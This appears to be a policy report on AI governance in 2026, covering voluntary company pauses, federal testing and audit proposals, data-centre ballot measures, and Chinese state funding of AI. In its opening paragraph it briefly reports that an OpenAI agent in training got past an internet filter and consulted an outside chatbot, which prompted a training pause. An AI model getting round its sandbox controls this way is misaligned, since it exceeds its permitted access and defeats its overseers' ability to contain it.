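OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work in these months without any order from Congress. In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI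 also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses came faster and went further than anything in the laws. But each company decided how long its pause lasted, and its competitors did not have to stop. Companies can also change their policies without a public vote. In February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer.

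The White House tried to formalize some of this self-restraint. On September 29, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The FRONTIER Act would also require auditors, and it would give the government their reports and let it fine a company that refused the auditors access. Congress has no legal right to be told if an auditor under the accord finds something alarming.

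### The agency that would do the testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The June draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director chosen by the secretary of commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can more easily reorganise or shrink CAISI.

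CAISI is very small. In the fiscal 2024 spending law, Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, and CAISI's funding appears to have stayed near that level in 2026, with a staff in the dozens. A testing office needs enough computing power and experts to examine several new models at once, though not a budget like an AI company's. Those experts can earn far more at the companies they are testing.

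The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory CAISI tests before release. It argues that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up, because CAISI could not block a model and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. President Trump's executive order of June 2 directs agencies to create a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and it rules out mandatory licensing. For both kinds of testing, the appropriations committees, which set agency budgets, may matter as much as the lawmakers who write the safety bills.

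### Failure or prudence?

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, thinks Congress is repeating its mistake with social media by waiting for documented harm. The Hugging Face break-in supports his view. It did limited damage but gave Congress a warning, and five months later no federal law required OpenAI to report the next one. Liccardo also says that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. If he is right, Congress is delaying even measures that few people oppose.

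Supporters of delay can point to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress had rushed the July text into law, it would have locked in the preemption terms that Trahan's November outline softens. Waiting also gives states time to try different approaches. And even when Congress passes a law quickly, the rules to carry it out can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

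The industry's case for caution is more mixed. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, warned that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of state AI laws in general, but it has little to do with the FRONTIER Act, whose audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Liccardo often hears another objection, that American safety rules would help China. He wants American laboratories and universities to work with Chinese counterparts on shared tests and ways to verify them, though such work would take years to replace domestic rules.

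Delaying permanent preemption makes sense because it is hard to undo and would end the states' experiments. Delaying an incident reporting rule is much harder to defend, since reporting costs a company little and would help Congress write the rest of the law. Congress could pass a reporting rule separately, but each side has a reason to refuse. Supporters of preemption would lose something they could offer in exchange for it, and supporters of stricter rules might worry that a small law would remove the pressure for a larger one.

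### The next Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and several have plans for AI legislation. Lieu, who will join the House leadership, is writing a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in place. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report loss of control and unsafe self-improvement promptly. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator, will enter the House.

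The committees may get in each other's way again. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. With at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. If the president vetoed it, they would need eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans to override the veto.

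## Data centres and the 2026 elections

Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier models by late 2026, but state and local governments control much of what data centres need to train and run these models. Data centres require land and electricity, and their owners usually want tax breaks. On November 3, 2026, voters in dozens of towns voted to limit data centres, and several states elected governors who had promised to stop approving new ones.

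### Land, electricity and taxes

Local zoning law sets out what an owner may build on each piece of land. Where it already allows data centres, a developer can often build after a technical review, and officials have few grounds to refuse. Elsewhere the city council or county board has to rezone the land first, and in Ohio residents who gather enough signatures can put that decision to a public vote. They can also propose a city charter amendment, which the council cannot repeal by itself. But some developers ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which can keep residents from learning about a project and opposing it. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the Texas governorship in November, wants developers to avoid agreements that keep project details from the public, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026).

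The developer also needs a grid connection. A large data centre can use as much power as a small city, so the utility and the grid operator study what they would have to build to supply it. Most of Texas has its own grid, which gives state officials unusual control over connections. O'Donovan reports in *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* that a 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off data centres in an emergency. Legislators wanted to prevent a repeat of the blackouts during a 2021 winter storm in which more than 200 people died, so the power to cut off a data centre does not depend on what its computers are doing.

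State utility commissions then decide who pays. A utility normally recovers the cost of new lines and power stations from its customers, plus a permitted profit. Suppose one data centre adds $100 million a year to the costs of a utility with two million other customers. If the commission spreads that cost among them, each pays $50 more a year. If it charges the data centre instead, the other customers pay nothing extra unless the company closes the site early. Regulators may demand long contracts or deposits to guard against that.

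Many states also exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption was designed for companies that invested at least $150 million and created about 50 well-paid jobs. Without it, a company buying $1 billion of servers for a site in Northern Virginia would have owed 6%:

$1 billion × 6% = $60 million

The company would owe a similar sum each time it replaced the servers. Virginia's legislative research agency, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, put the industry's savings at $928 million in fiscal 2023 (*Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024).

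Virginia would not have collected all of that by abolishing the exemption, since some companies would have built elsewhere. In 2019 the same agency estimated that 90% of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. If that was still true in 2023, taxing the remaining 10% would have raised only about $93 million. But the estimate assumes that other states keep their exemptions. If all the states ended their exemptions together, companies would have much less reason to build elsewhere, so the states are losing money partly because they compete with one another.

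Counties can gain revenue from the same data centres because they collect property tax on them. Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, received about $1.2 billion from its data centres in fiscal 2026, roughly 39% of its budget, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), a repost that cites Fortune. A county official can therefore have good reason to approve a project that costs the state money.

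### The local votes

Ballotpedia and CNBC identified 41 local measures affecting data centres in ten states, The Free Press Journal reports. Voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after officials had counted the votes on all 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where 75% voted against extra restrictions on industrial projects, including data centres (KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*).

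Other trackers get different totals. Rosebud Consulting counted 44 approved restrictions as well as the defeat in Harwood, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Rosebud and Ballotpedia both list 21 measures in Ohio, so they probably disagree about which measures elsewhere concern data centres. For example, one Kansas measure in the count of 41 banned a type of battery storage, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The Ohio Capital Journal found 47 measures, with two results still outstanding when WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cited its count.

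The election-night total of 33 included only measures that had passed or were leading, according to News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). Ballotpedia's separate count covers the whole of 2026. By November 4 it had 47 decided measures, and 46 of them favoured greater limits, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

All the trackers show the vote going the same way, but their totals combine outright bans with much milder rules. The table groups Ohio's 21 measures by what they do, using the unofficial results in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

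| Type of measure | Number in Ohio | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | 3 | Hubbard: 76% in favour |
| Limit on size | 8 | Trenton: nothing above 25 megawatts; 80% in favour |
| Vote on a particular rezoning or agreement | 5 | Wilmington: four rezonings reversed, each by at least 79% |
| Review, public vote or financial conditions | 4 | Grove City: citywide vote on any large project; 54.6% in favour |
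| Advisory question | 1 | Monroeville: 87% against allowing data centres |

Unlike these measures, a moratorium temporarily halts approvals while officials write new rules. Voters in Maine adopted one lasting 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that was closer to a ban, prohibiting for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless another public vote reverses the prohibition.

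A size limit can amount to a ban for AI companies. An ordinary data centre may fit under a 25-megawatt limit, but a large AI campus needs far more power. The project that San Marcos, Texas, rejected in February would have used 200 megawatts, according to *Local political revolts threaten to derail US data center projects* in Tom's Hardware.

More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than elected officials, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Voters in Piqua, Ohio, also recalled three commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, a year after the commission approved a Meta data centre. In Urbana, 73% voted to recall the mayor. These recalls may make officials more cautious even in towns that never hold a vote on data centres.

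### What the exit polls can show

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, which together make the widely quoted 56%. Voters could consider several issues crucial, so the figure does not mean that AI decided the election. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the answers can't show which one people had in mind. The Associated Press's *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that data centre regulation was not among the top issues for most voters. Anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran also shaped the election, in which Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress.

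There is much better evidence that people don't want a data centre nearby. In the NBC poll, 76% said they would oppose one in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a local data centre, though they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

In an August survey described in The Conversation, researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Some 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Yet two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Many people probably dislike AI in general but object to a particular data centre because of its noise or water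 use.

The four best-known winners who had called for a pause on the way to a governorship did not all mean the same thing:

- Gina Hinojosa in Texas promised to halt all approvals until the legislature passed protections for residents.
- Amy Acton in Ohio wanted a conditional moratorium, so a developer that met a list of requirements could still build.
- Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia called for a moratorium on new construction.
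- David Crowley in Wisconsin at first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. He also promised to abolish the state's sales tax exemption.

The first three won governorships that Republicans had held. Across the country, 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported bans or moratoriums and 32 supported stronger regulation, according to a tracking project cited by the Associated Press. But opposition to data centres did not necessarily win these races. Keith Durkin, who directs a civics institute at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that this opposition was hard to separate from broader worries about household costs and taxes.

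### What AI money bought

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the politics of AI. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit, and the donor details also draw on Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Two races with candidates backed by Leading the Future were undecided when NDTV Profit published its figures.

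| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The two networks fought each other directly over Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but Leading the Future lost support as a result. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

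By late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis reported in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). A late exception was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, from two committees on Leading the Future's side. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either network, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. But he was mostly trying to keep Republicans in power, so counting this as AI money would be misleading.

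Companies can also lobby whoever wins. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $2.9 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, each a company record. Lobbyists trying to block a federal law have an easier task than those trying to pass one, because they need to win at only one veto point.

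Local ballots have no such veto point. The industry lost nearly every vote. It and its allies outspent citizen campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate reported by Capital B. The estimate comes from Data Center Resistance, a group on the citizen campaigns' side, and the real ratio could be much lower.

### What stopped and what went ahead

Projects already under construction will mostly continue. State law often gives a developer a vested right to finish a project once it has final approval, even if voters later change the rules. WVXU reports that Ohio projects that already had permits were expected to proceed largely as planned. The elections matter more for data centres due to open in 2028 and later.

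Local opposition had already ended some projects. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, expecting the zoning to allow construction. In October 2026, after residents objected, it dropped its plan for four data centre buildings and agreed never to build data centres on the land. It also promised the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing. Loudoun gets 39% of its budget from data centres, so a county that depends on the tax can still refuse one.

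Developers in Pennsylvania had halted or delayed more than a quarter of over 90 planned data centre projects following local opposition, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*, which cites Channel NewsAsia. National figures are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware said in April that half of planned data centres faced delays, but shortages of power and electrical equipment had caused some of them.

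#### The pause in Texas

Texas matters most because it accounts for nearly 30% of the American data centre capacity due to open in 2028, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse). In 2025 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor whom Hinojosa defeated, called the state the epicentre of AI development. In 2026 he paused new grid connections and environmental permits in stages, pending an audit due to finish in December. On September 21 he ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data centre permits, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause* (2026).

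The pause was less strict than it first appeared. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state was still issuing some permits, and officials then shut down the automatic permitting system. Critics said the order had no clear timetable and did not cover most of the medium-sized projects proposed in the state.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and can probably extend the pause by herself. She has said she does not think she can stop projects the state has already approved. She needs the legislature to end tax breaks or give towns a say, and Republicans still control the Senate, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026). She also inherits utility and environmental commissioners whom Abbott appointed to six-year terms. But some Republicans want new rules too. State senator Charles Perry's bill on cooling,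 water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks has 15 joint authors, a Senate majority, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*.

Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research estimates that her victory puts about 13 gigawatts of planned capacity at risk. He expects projects with power, permits and steel to continue, and those with power but no environmental permit to be delayed by 12 to 18 months. He wrote that those with neither would "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere".

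The national effect depends on how many of them move. As an illustration, suppose a pause delays half of the Texas capacity due in 2028 past the end of that year:

30% × 50% = 15%

If none of the delayed projects move to other states, the United States would add about 15% less data-centre capacity in 2028 than planned. If half of them open on time in other states, the loss would be about 7.5%. Ohio and Georgia also have large plans, so the loss would be greater if they paused too and neighbouring states did not make up the difference.

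#### A federal bill that does both

On November 19 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would make large data centres pay more for electricity but also help developers build them faster. It would direct federal energy regulators to protect other customers from the costs of data centres that need more than 20 megawatts, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). Utilities would have to report their electricity sales to data centres separately, which would give the public information that is often hard to find.

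Under the BAAJA bill, data centres could pay about $55 billion towards transmission lines over ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy, according to a sponsor's estimate cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026). At $5.5 billion a year, the full charge would be less than 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on capital projects in 2026, and it would help households far more than it would slow the companies.

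The bill would also speed up approvals for data centres and power plants, as WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026) reports. Major environmental groups opposed the bill because it would weaken environmental review. It then went to the House. Senator Mark Warner has proposed stricter rules that would require data centres to disclose their emissions and their energy and water use, and to meet efficiency standards to qualify for tax benefits, according to Crowell & Moring.

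### Local costs or AI development?

The typical ballot measure limits how much power a data centre can use or how much land it can occupy. It applies equally to a data centre that trains a frontier model and one that stores family photographs, and it gives residents no right to see safety tests or incident reports. Voters who wanted to slow AI could use these measures, and Congress had given them no more direct way to do so.

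One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether money would settle the objection. In October President Trump urged developers to pay residents a "dividend", and two days after the election OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. If higher payments and quieter cooling equipment win over most opponents, building will resume and Americans will have no more control over what companies train than they do now. But such offers can fail. Some Pennsylvania residents said one developer's offer of $10,000 per household was too little, and people who fear AI itself have no reason to accept.

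Limits on building data centres can still slow AI development, whatever voters intended. Technology companies were already short of computing power before the election. OpenAI's leaders discussed whether to lower their expectations for data centre capacity in 2027, and Anthropic had warned investors that moratoriums could delay facilities it needs, according to Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. But the companies would decide how to divide the computing power they had. They could protect the training of their next models and ration customers' use, in which case development of the most powerful AI would slow least. A shortage would also favour companies that built early, because data centres with permits and power become more valuable when rivals can't get their own.

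A project that moves from Texas to Louisiana takes its jobs, noise and electricity demand with it, but stays under federal law, so Congress could still regulate it. One that moves abroad, perhaps to the Gulf monarchies, would be beyond the reach of American voters, and the US government's main remaining control over it would be export licences for its chips. Days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

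## How China funds AI and who checks the spending

Technology companies account for most of China's AI spending, but state banks, state investment funds and local budgets support them. Much of this public money never goes before a legislature. Chinese local governments usually compete to attract data centres and often help pay for them, whereas many American towns voted in 2026 to keep them out. China's central government can stop projects, and has done so mainly when they wasted money.

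### Where the money comes from

China's internet companies spend the most on AI. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before, according to BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan on capital projects in the first half of 2026, according to research by the American firm Rhodium Group cited in World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, was 170 billion yuan in 2025 but minus 16 billion in those six months. They have begun borrowing more and selling short-term investments.

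The model developers Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan from investors in the first eight months of 2026, compared with about 9 billion in all of 2025.

State banks are the second source of funding. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu's digest of the Rhodium research, the large companies rely on their own cash and bank loans, and 54.3% of computing projects involve finance leases, in which a leasing company buys the equipment and the operator repays the cost over several years. The government also directs credit. Caixin Global (2025) reported in September that China's three policy banks, which lend for government purposes, would soon launch a 500 billion yuan programme for AI and other new industries. As companies use up their own cash, the state gains influence over them through the banks.

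The third source is the guidance fund, an investment fund that a central or local government sets up to draw other capital into chosen industries. By the end of 2024, these funds had 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That figure exaggerates their size because it includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid, as well as funds for ordinary infrastructure. Nearly a quarter of the funds' capital from 2000 to 2023 went to AI-related firms.

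The central government's main funds for chips and AI are large even by these standards. The table uses Wang's figures.

| Fund | Year | Capital, billion yuan | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| National chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 | The same |
| National chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 | The same, with more for AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
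| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 2025 | 60 | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | 100 | Start-ups in AI, quantum technology, medicine and other fields |

Adding these sums together would count some money twice, because the third chip fund is itself an investor in the AI fund.

Local governments add their own subsidies. In 2025 Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting computing power, and some western provinces cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. The credit rating agency Moody's also lists land, faster approvals and tax incentives, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concludes that state support has made the industry more competitive, although private companies account for most of its growth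 and officials have allocated scarce AI chips inefficiently.

### How much China spends, and the state's share

Estimates for 2026 range from $100 billion to $220 billion, mainly because they count different things. The Goldman Sachs figure below comes from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Rhodium's from ChinaTechNews's *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn as labs earn less* (2026), and Moody's from Caixin Global (2026). The broadest estimate, by a team affiliated with the Chinese think tank China Finance 40 Forum, appears in The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

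| Estimate for 2026 | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Capital expenditure of Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu | About $100 billion |
| Rhodium Group | AI infrastructure, based on 13 listed companies | $139 billion |
| Moody's | Spending by leading technology companies | $140–165 billion |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | All AI capital expenditure, plus training and running models | $220 billion |

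The $220 billion figure is the best estimate of total spending because it covers more than the largest companies. It consists of $160 billion in capital expenditure and $60 billion for training and running models. It may count some computing twice, once when a company builds a data centre and again when another company rents it. Even so, it is only about a quarter of the same team's estimate for the United States.

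None of these estimates separates out the state's share. The nearest figure is for 2025, when Bank of America expected government to supply $56 billion of the $84–98 billion that China would invest, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). If the government spent the same amount in 2026, its share of the broader total would be:

$56 billion ÷ $220 billion ≈ 25%

A reported government plan gives a similar result. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had announced that figure in January 2025. The sum works out at about $59 billion a year, or 27% of the total. But the officials were projecting all the investment the network would attract, which could include private money.

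A third method gives a much lower estimate. Subtracting Rhodium's $139 billion for companies from the $160 billion in capital expenditure leaves $21 billion for everyone else, less than 10% of the total. That share would be too low if Rhodium's companies include state-owned telecoms operators. A quarter is therefore a reasonable guess for direct state spending, with a wide margin of error. This guess leaves out cheap loans and discounted land, so the state's real contribution is larger.

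### What the National People's Congress sees

China's constitution gives the power to approve the central budget to the National People's Congress (NPC), a legislature of almost 3,000 deputies that meets for about a week each March. The Communist Party controls who can become a deputy and what comes to a vote.

The Ministry of Finance presents the budget in four accounts, which cover ordinary taxes and spending, special funds with their own income (such as land sales), profits from state companies, and social insurance. The National People's Congress approves the central budget, and local congresses approve local ones.

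China's budget figures are too broad to show what the state spends on AI. In the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026), central spending on science and technology rises by 10% to 426.4 billion yuan. The ministry promises to support "embodied artificial intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines, but gives no figure for it. It also sets aside 800 billion yuan from very long-term government bonds for "major national strategies" and security. According to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026), the reported data-centre network would depend partly on such bonds. Deputies may therefore have approved money for the network without voting on data centres.

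Deputies to China's National People's Congress approved the 2026 budget by 2,745 votes to 11, with 6 abstentions, according to Changhao (2026) of the specialist site NPC Observer. The financial year had started on January 1, more than two months earlier. Chinese law lets the government keep spending while it waits for the vote.

The full NPC has never rejected a budget, though deputies sometimes show displeasure. In 2013, roughly a fifth of them voted against the budget or abstained. In April 1999, a bill to replace road fees with a fuel tax fell one vote short of the majority it needed in the smaller Standing Committee, which meets throughout the year. The committee passed a revised version six months later. NPC committees also examine the draft budget and question officials about audit findings. The finance ministry acknowledges that the NPC has raised problems such as hidden local debt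 and irregular subsidies, so the legislature learns about some failures.

#### Money outside the vote

State investment funds largely escape even this limited review. The finance ministry is the largest shareholder in the third chip fund, but it committed only 60 billion of the 344 billion yuan. Six large state banks promised about a third of the capital, and state companies and other public investors supplied most of the rest. The central budget includes the ministry's contribution but not the banks'. Once the fund has its money, its managers choose the investments without returning to the NPC.

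Officials can also change the plan during the year. In 2025 the central government withdrew some capital from its investment funds, which reduced its spending from state-company profits. The finance ministry told deputies about this the following March, in one sentence that did not name the funds.

### The checks that do operate

Four other checks have more effect on public money than the NPC's vote does.

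The planning commission, formally the National Development and Reform Commission, reviews large projects and sets the conditions for approving them. It can refuse a project before anyone has spent much, which makes it the most useful of the four. But it also promotes AI and helps design the national computing network, so it judges projects that serve its own goals.

The National Audit Office examines government departments, state companies and public funds. It is part of the government and answers to the premier, whereas the American Government Accountability Office works for Congress. Since 2018 a Party commission headed by Xi Jinping has also directed its work. The office's auditors report to the NPC's Standing Committee each year and can pass suspected crimes to investigators.

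Those investigators belong to the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption body, and its state counterpart. They can hold a suspect for months without access to a lawyer before prosecutors take over. Officials have good reason to fear them, but they answer to the Party leadership and usually start investigating after the money is gone.

Competition among cities and provinces is supposed to be the fourth check, because a city that backs bad companies should fall behind. Wang explains that this often fails because officials usually move to a new post every three to five years, so they favour projects that will look successful before they leave. They also tend to copy one another when Beijing names a priority. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical.

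Investors protect themselves through the terms of their deals. More than 80% of Chinese venture deals require the company to buy back its shares if it misses a target, such as a date for going public, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. This discourages founders from wasting money, but also from pursuing research that takes ten years to earn a return.

### The chip factory that Wuhan never got

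Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) shows how a project can pass all of these checks at the start. Its founders set it up in November 2017 with the Wuhan district of Dongxihu. They planned to spend 128 billion yuan (almost $20 billion) on factories for advanced chips, although none of them had built such a factory before.

A little-known Beijing company held 90% of HSMC and promised 1.8 billion yuan in capital. The district held the other 10% and paid its 200 million yuan. The Beijing company never paid its share, so it had no money at risk. HSMC could still use the district's support to win over contractors and lenders. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, a respected former research chief at Taiwan's TSMC, as chief executive.

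In December 2019 HSMC held a ceremony for the arrival of an ASML lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips. Within weeks the company had pledged the unused machine to a local bank as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. By then a court had frozen some of HSMC's land in a dispute over unpaid construction work.

The district government publicly admitted in July 2020 that HSMC was badly short of money and that work could stop at any time. By its count, the project had absorbed 15.3 billion yuan by the end of 2019. It is unclear how much of that was public money. The district took over the company in November 2020, but in February 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff to leave, having produced no commercial chips.

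In October 2020 the planning commission criticised companies that entered the chip business without experience, technology or skilled staff, and local governments that supported them blindly. It said officials who caused heavy losses would have to answer for them. The criticism was fair but late, because a basic check on whether the majority owner had paid for its shares would have exposed the problem in 2018. Dongxihu's officials had little reason to make that check, since Beijing wanted chips, and a factory of this size would have greatly advanced their careers.

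### The chip fund and Tsinghua Unigroup

The national chip fund's managers had far more expertise than a Wuhan district, but that did not prevent corruption. In the summer of 2022 the discipline commission announced investigations of Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager; Lu Jun, the former head of the company that managed its investments; and several of their colleagues. The managers had great discretion over who received the money, and outsiders saw little of how they made those decisions.

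At about the same time, investigators detained Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup. Tsinghua University owned 51% of Unigroup through a holding company, and Zhao's investment company owned the rest. Zhao had bought chip businesses with borrowed money and in 2015 tried to buy the American memory maker Micron for $23 billion. The chip fund had agreed that year to invest up to 10 billion yuan in Unigroup, and a state policy bank had promised it more.

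Unigroup defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond in November 2020, when it owed roughly 200 billion yuan. State-owned banks had kept lending to it, probably because they assumed the government would support a national champion. A court restructured the group, and a state-backed consortium took control in 2022.

In March 2023 the discipline commission accused Zhao of treating a state company as his private domain and passing profitable business to friends and relatives. A court in Jilin province convicted him in May 2025 of crimes that included embezzling about 470 million yuan of state assets. It gave him a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, a sentence that is usually commuted to life imprisonment.

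Zhao publicly attacked Unigroup's restructuring seven months before his detention, claiming it undervalued state property. He may still have been guilty, but without independent courts or an independent press, it is hard to tell how much the case was about corruption and how much about silencing a critic. For the same reason, the public cannot judge whether the chip fund's other investments were sound.

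The government expanded the programme after punishing the managers. Yangtze Memory, the chipmaker that Unigroup had founded with the fund and the province of Hubei, kept operating. In 2024, two years after the arrests, the government launched a third phase of the chip fund that was larger than the first two combined.

### Too many data centres

Beijing has acted sooner against surplus data centres. A national plan was supposed to send heavy computing to western provinces, where power is cheap. Instead, developers and local governments proposed more than 500 data centres in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces, Wang writes. Many centres built since 2023 stood idle or used 20 to 30% of their capacity.

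In July 2025 Xi asked a meeting of officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. The planning commission tightened its approvals that year. Developers of new data centres had to show they had secured electricity and that customers would use enough of the capacity, and local governments could no longer take part in small projects. Officials also began work on a network to sell spare computing power from existing centres. More than 100 projects have ended.

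These curbs probably prevented a lot of bad investment. China's central government can order a local project to stop, but it has not been able to stop local officials from wanting new ones. In its 2026 budget report, the finance ministry complained that some local governments still offered irregular subsidies "despite repeated prohibitions". *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* (2026) reports that a Party publication warned again in November 2026 about data centres without enough customers, but its publisher, Radar Digital, is a marketing site and a weak source.

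### Do guidance funds choose well?

The scandals could suggest that state funds simply pick bad companies, but the best study of their AI investments is more favourable. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, compared them with private venture capital funds in China and found three differences:

- State funds invest across more of the country, while private funds concentrate in rich coastal regions.
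- State funds choose firms that look weaker beforehand, but these firms then grow faster than the ones that private funds choose.
- Private funds tend to follow state funds, especially when a firm's home government has invested directly in a weak-looking firm.

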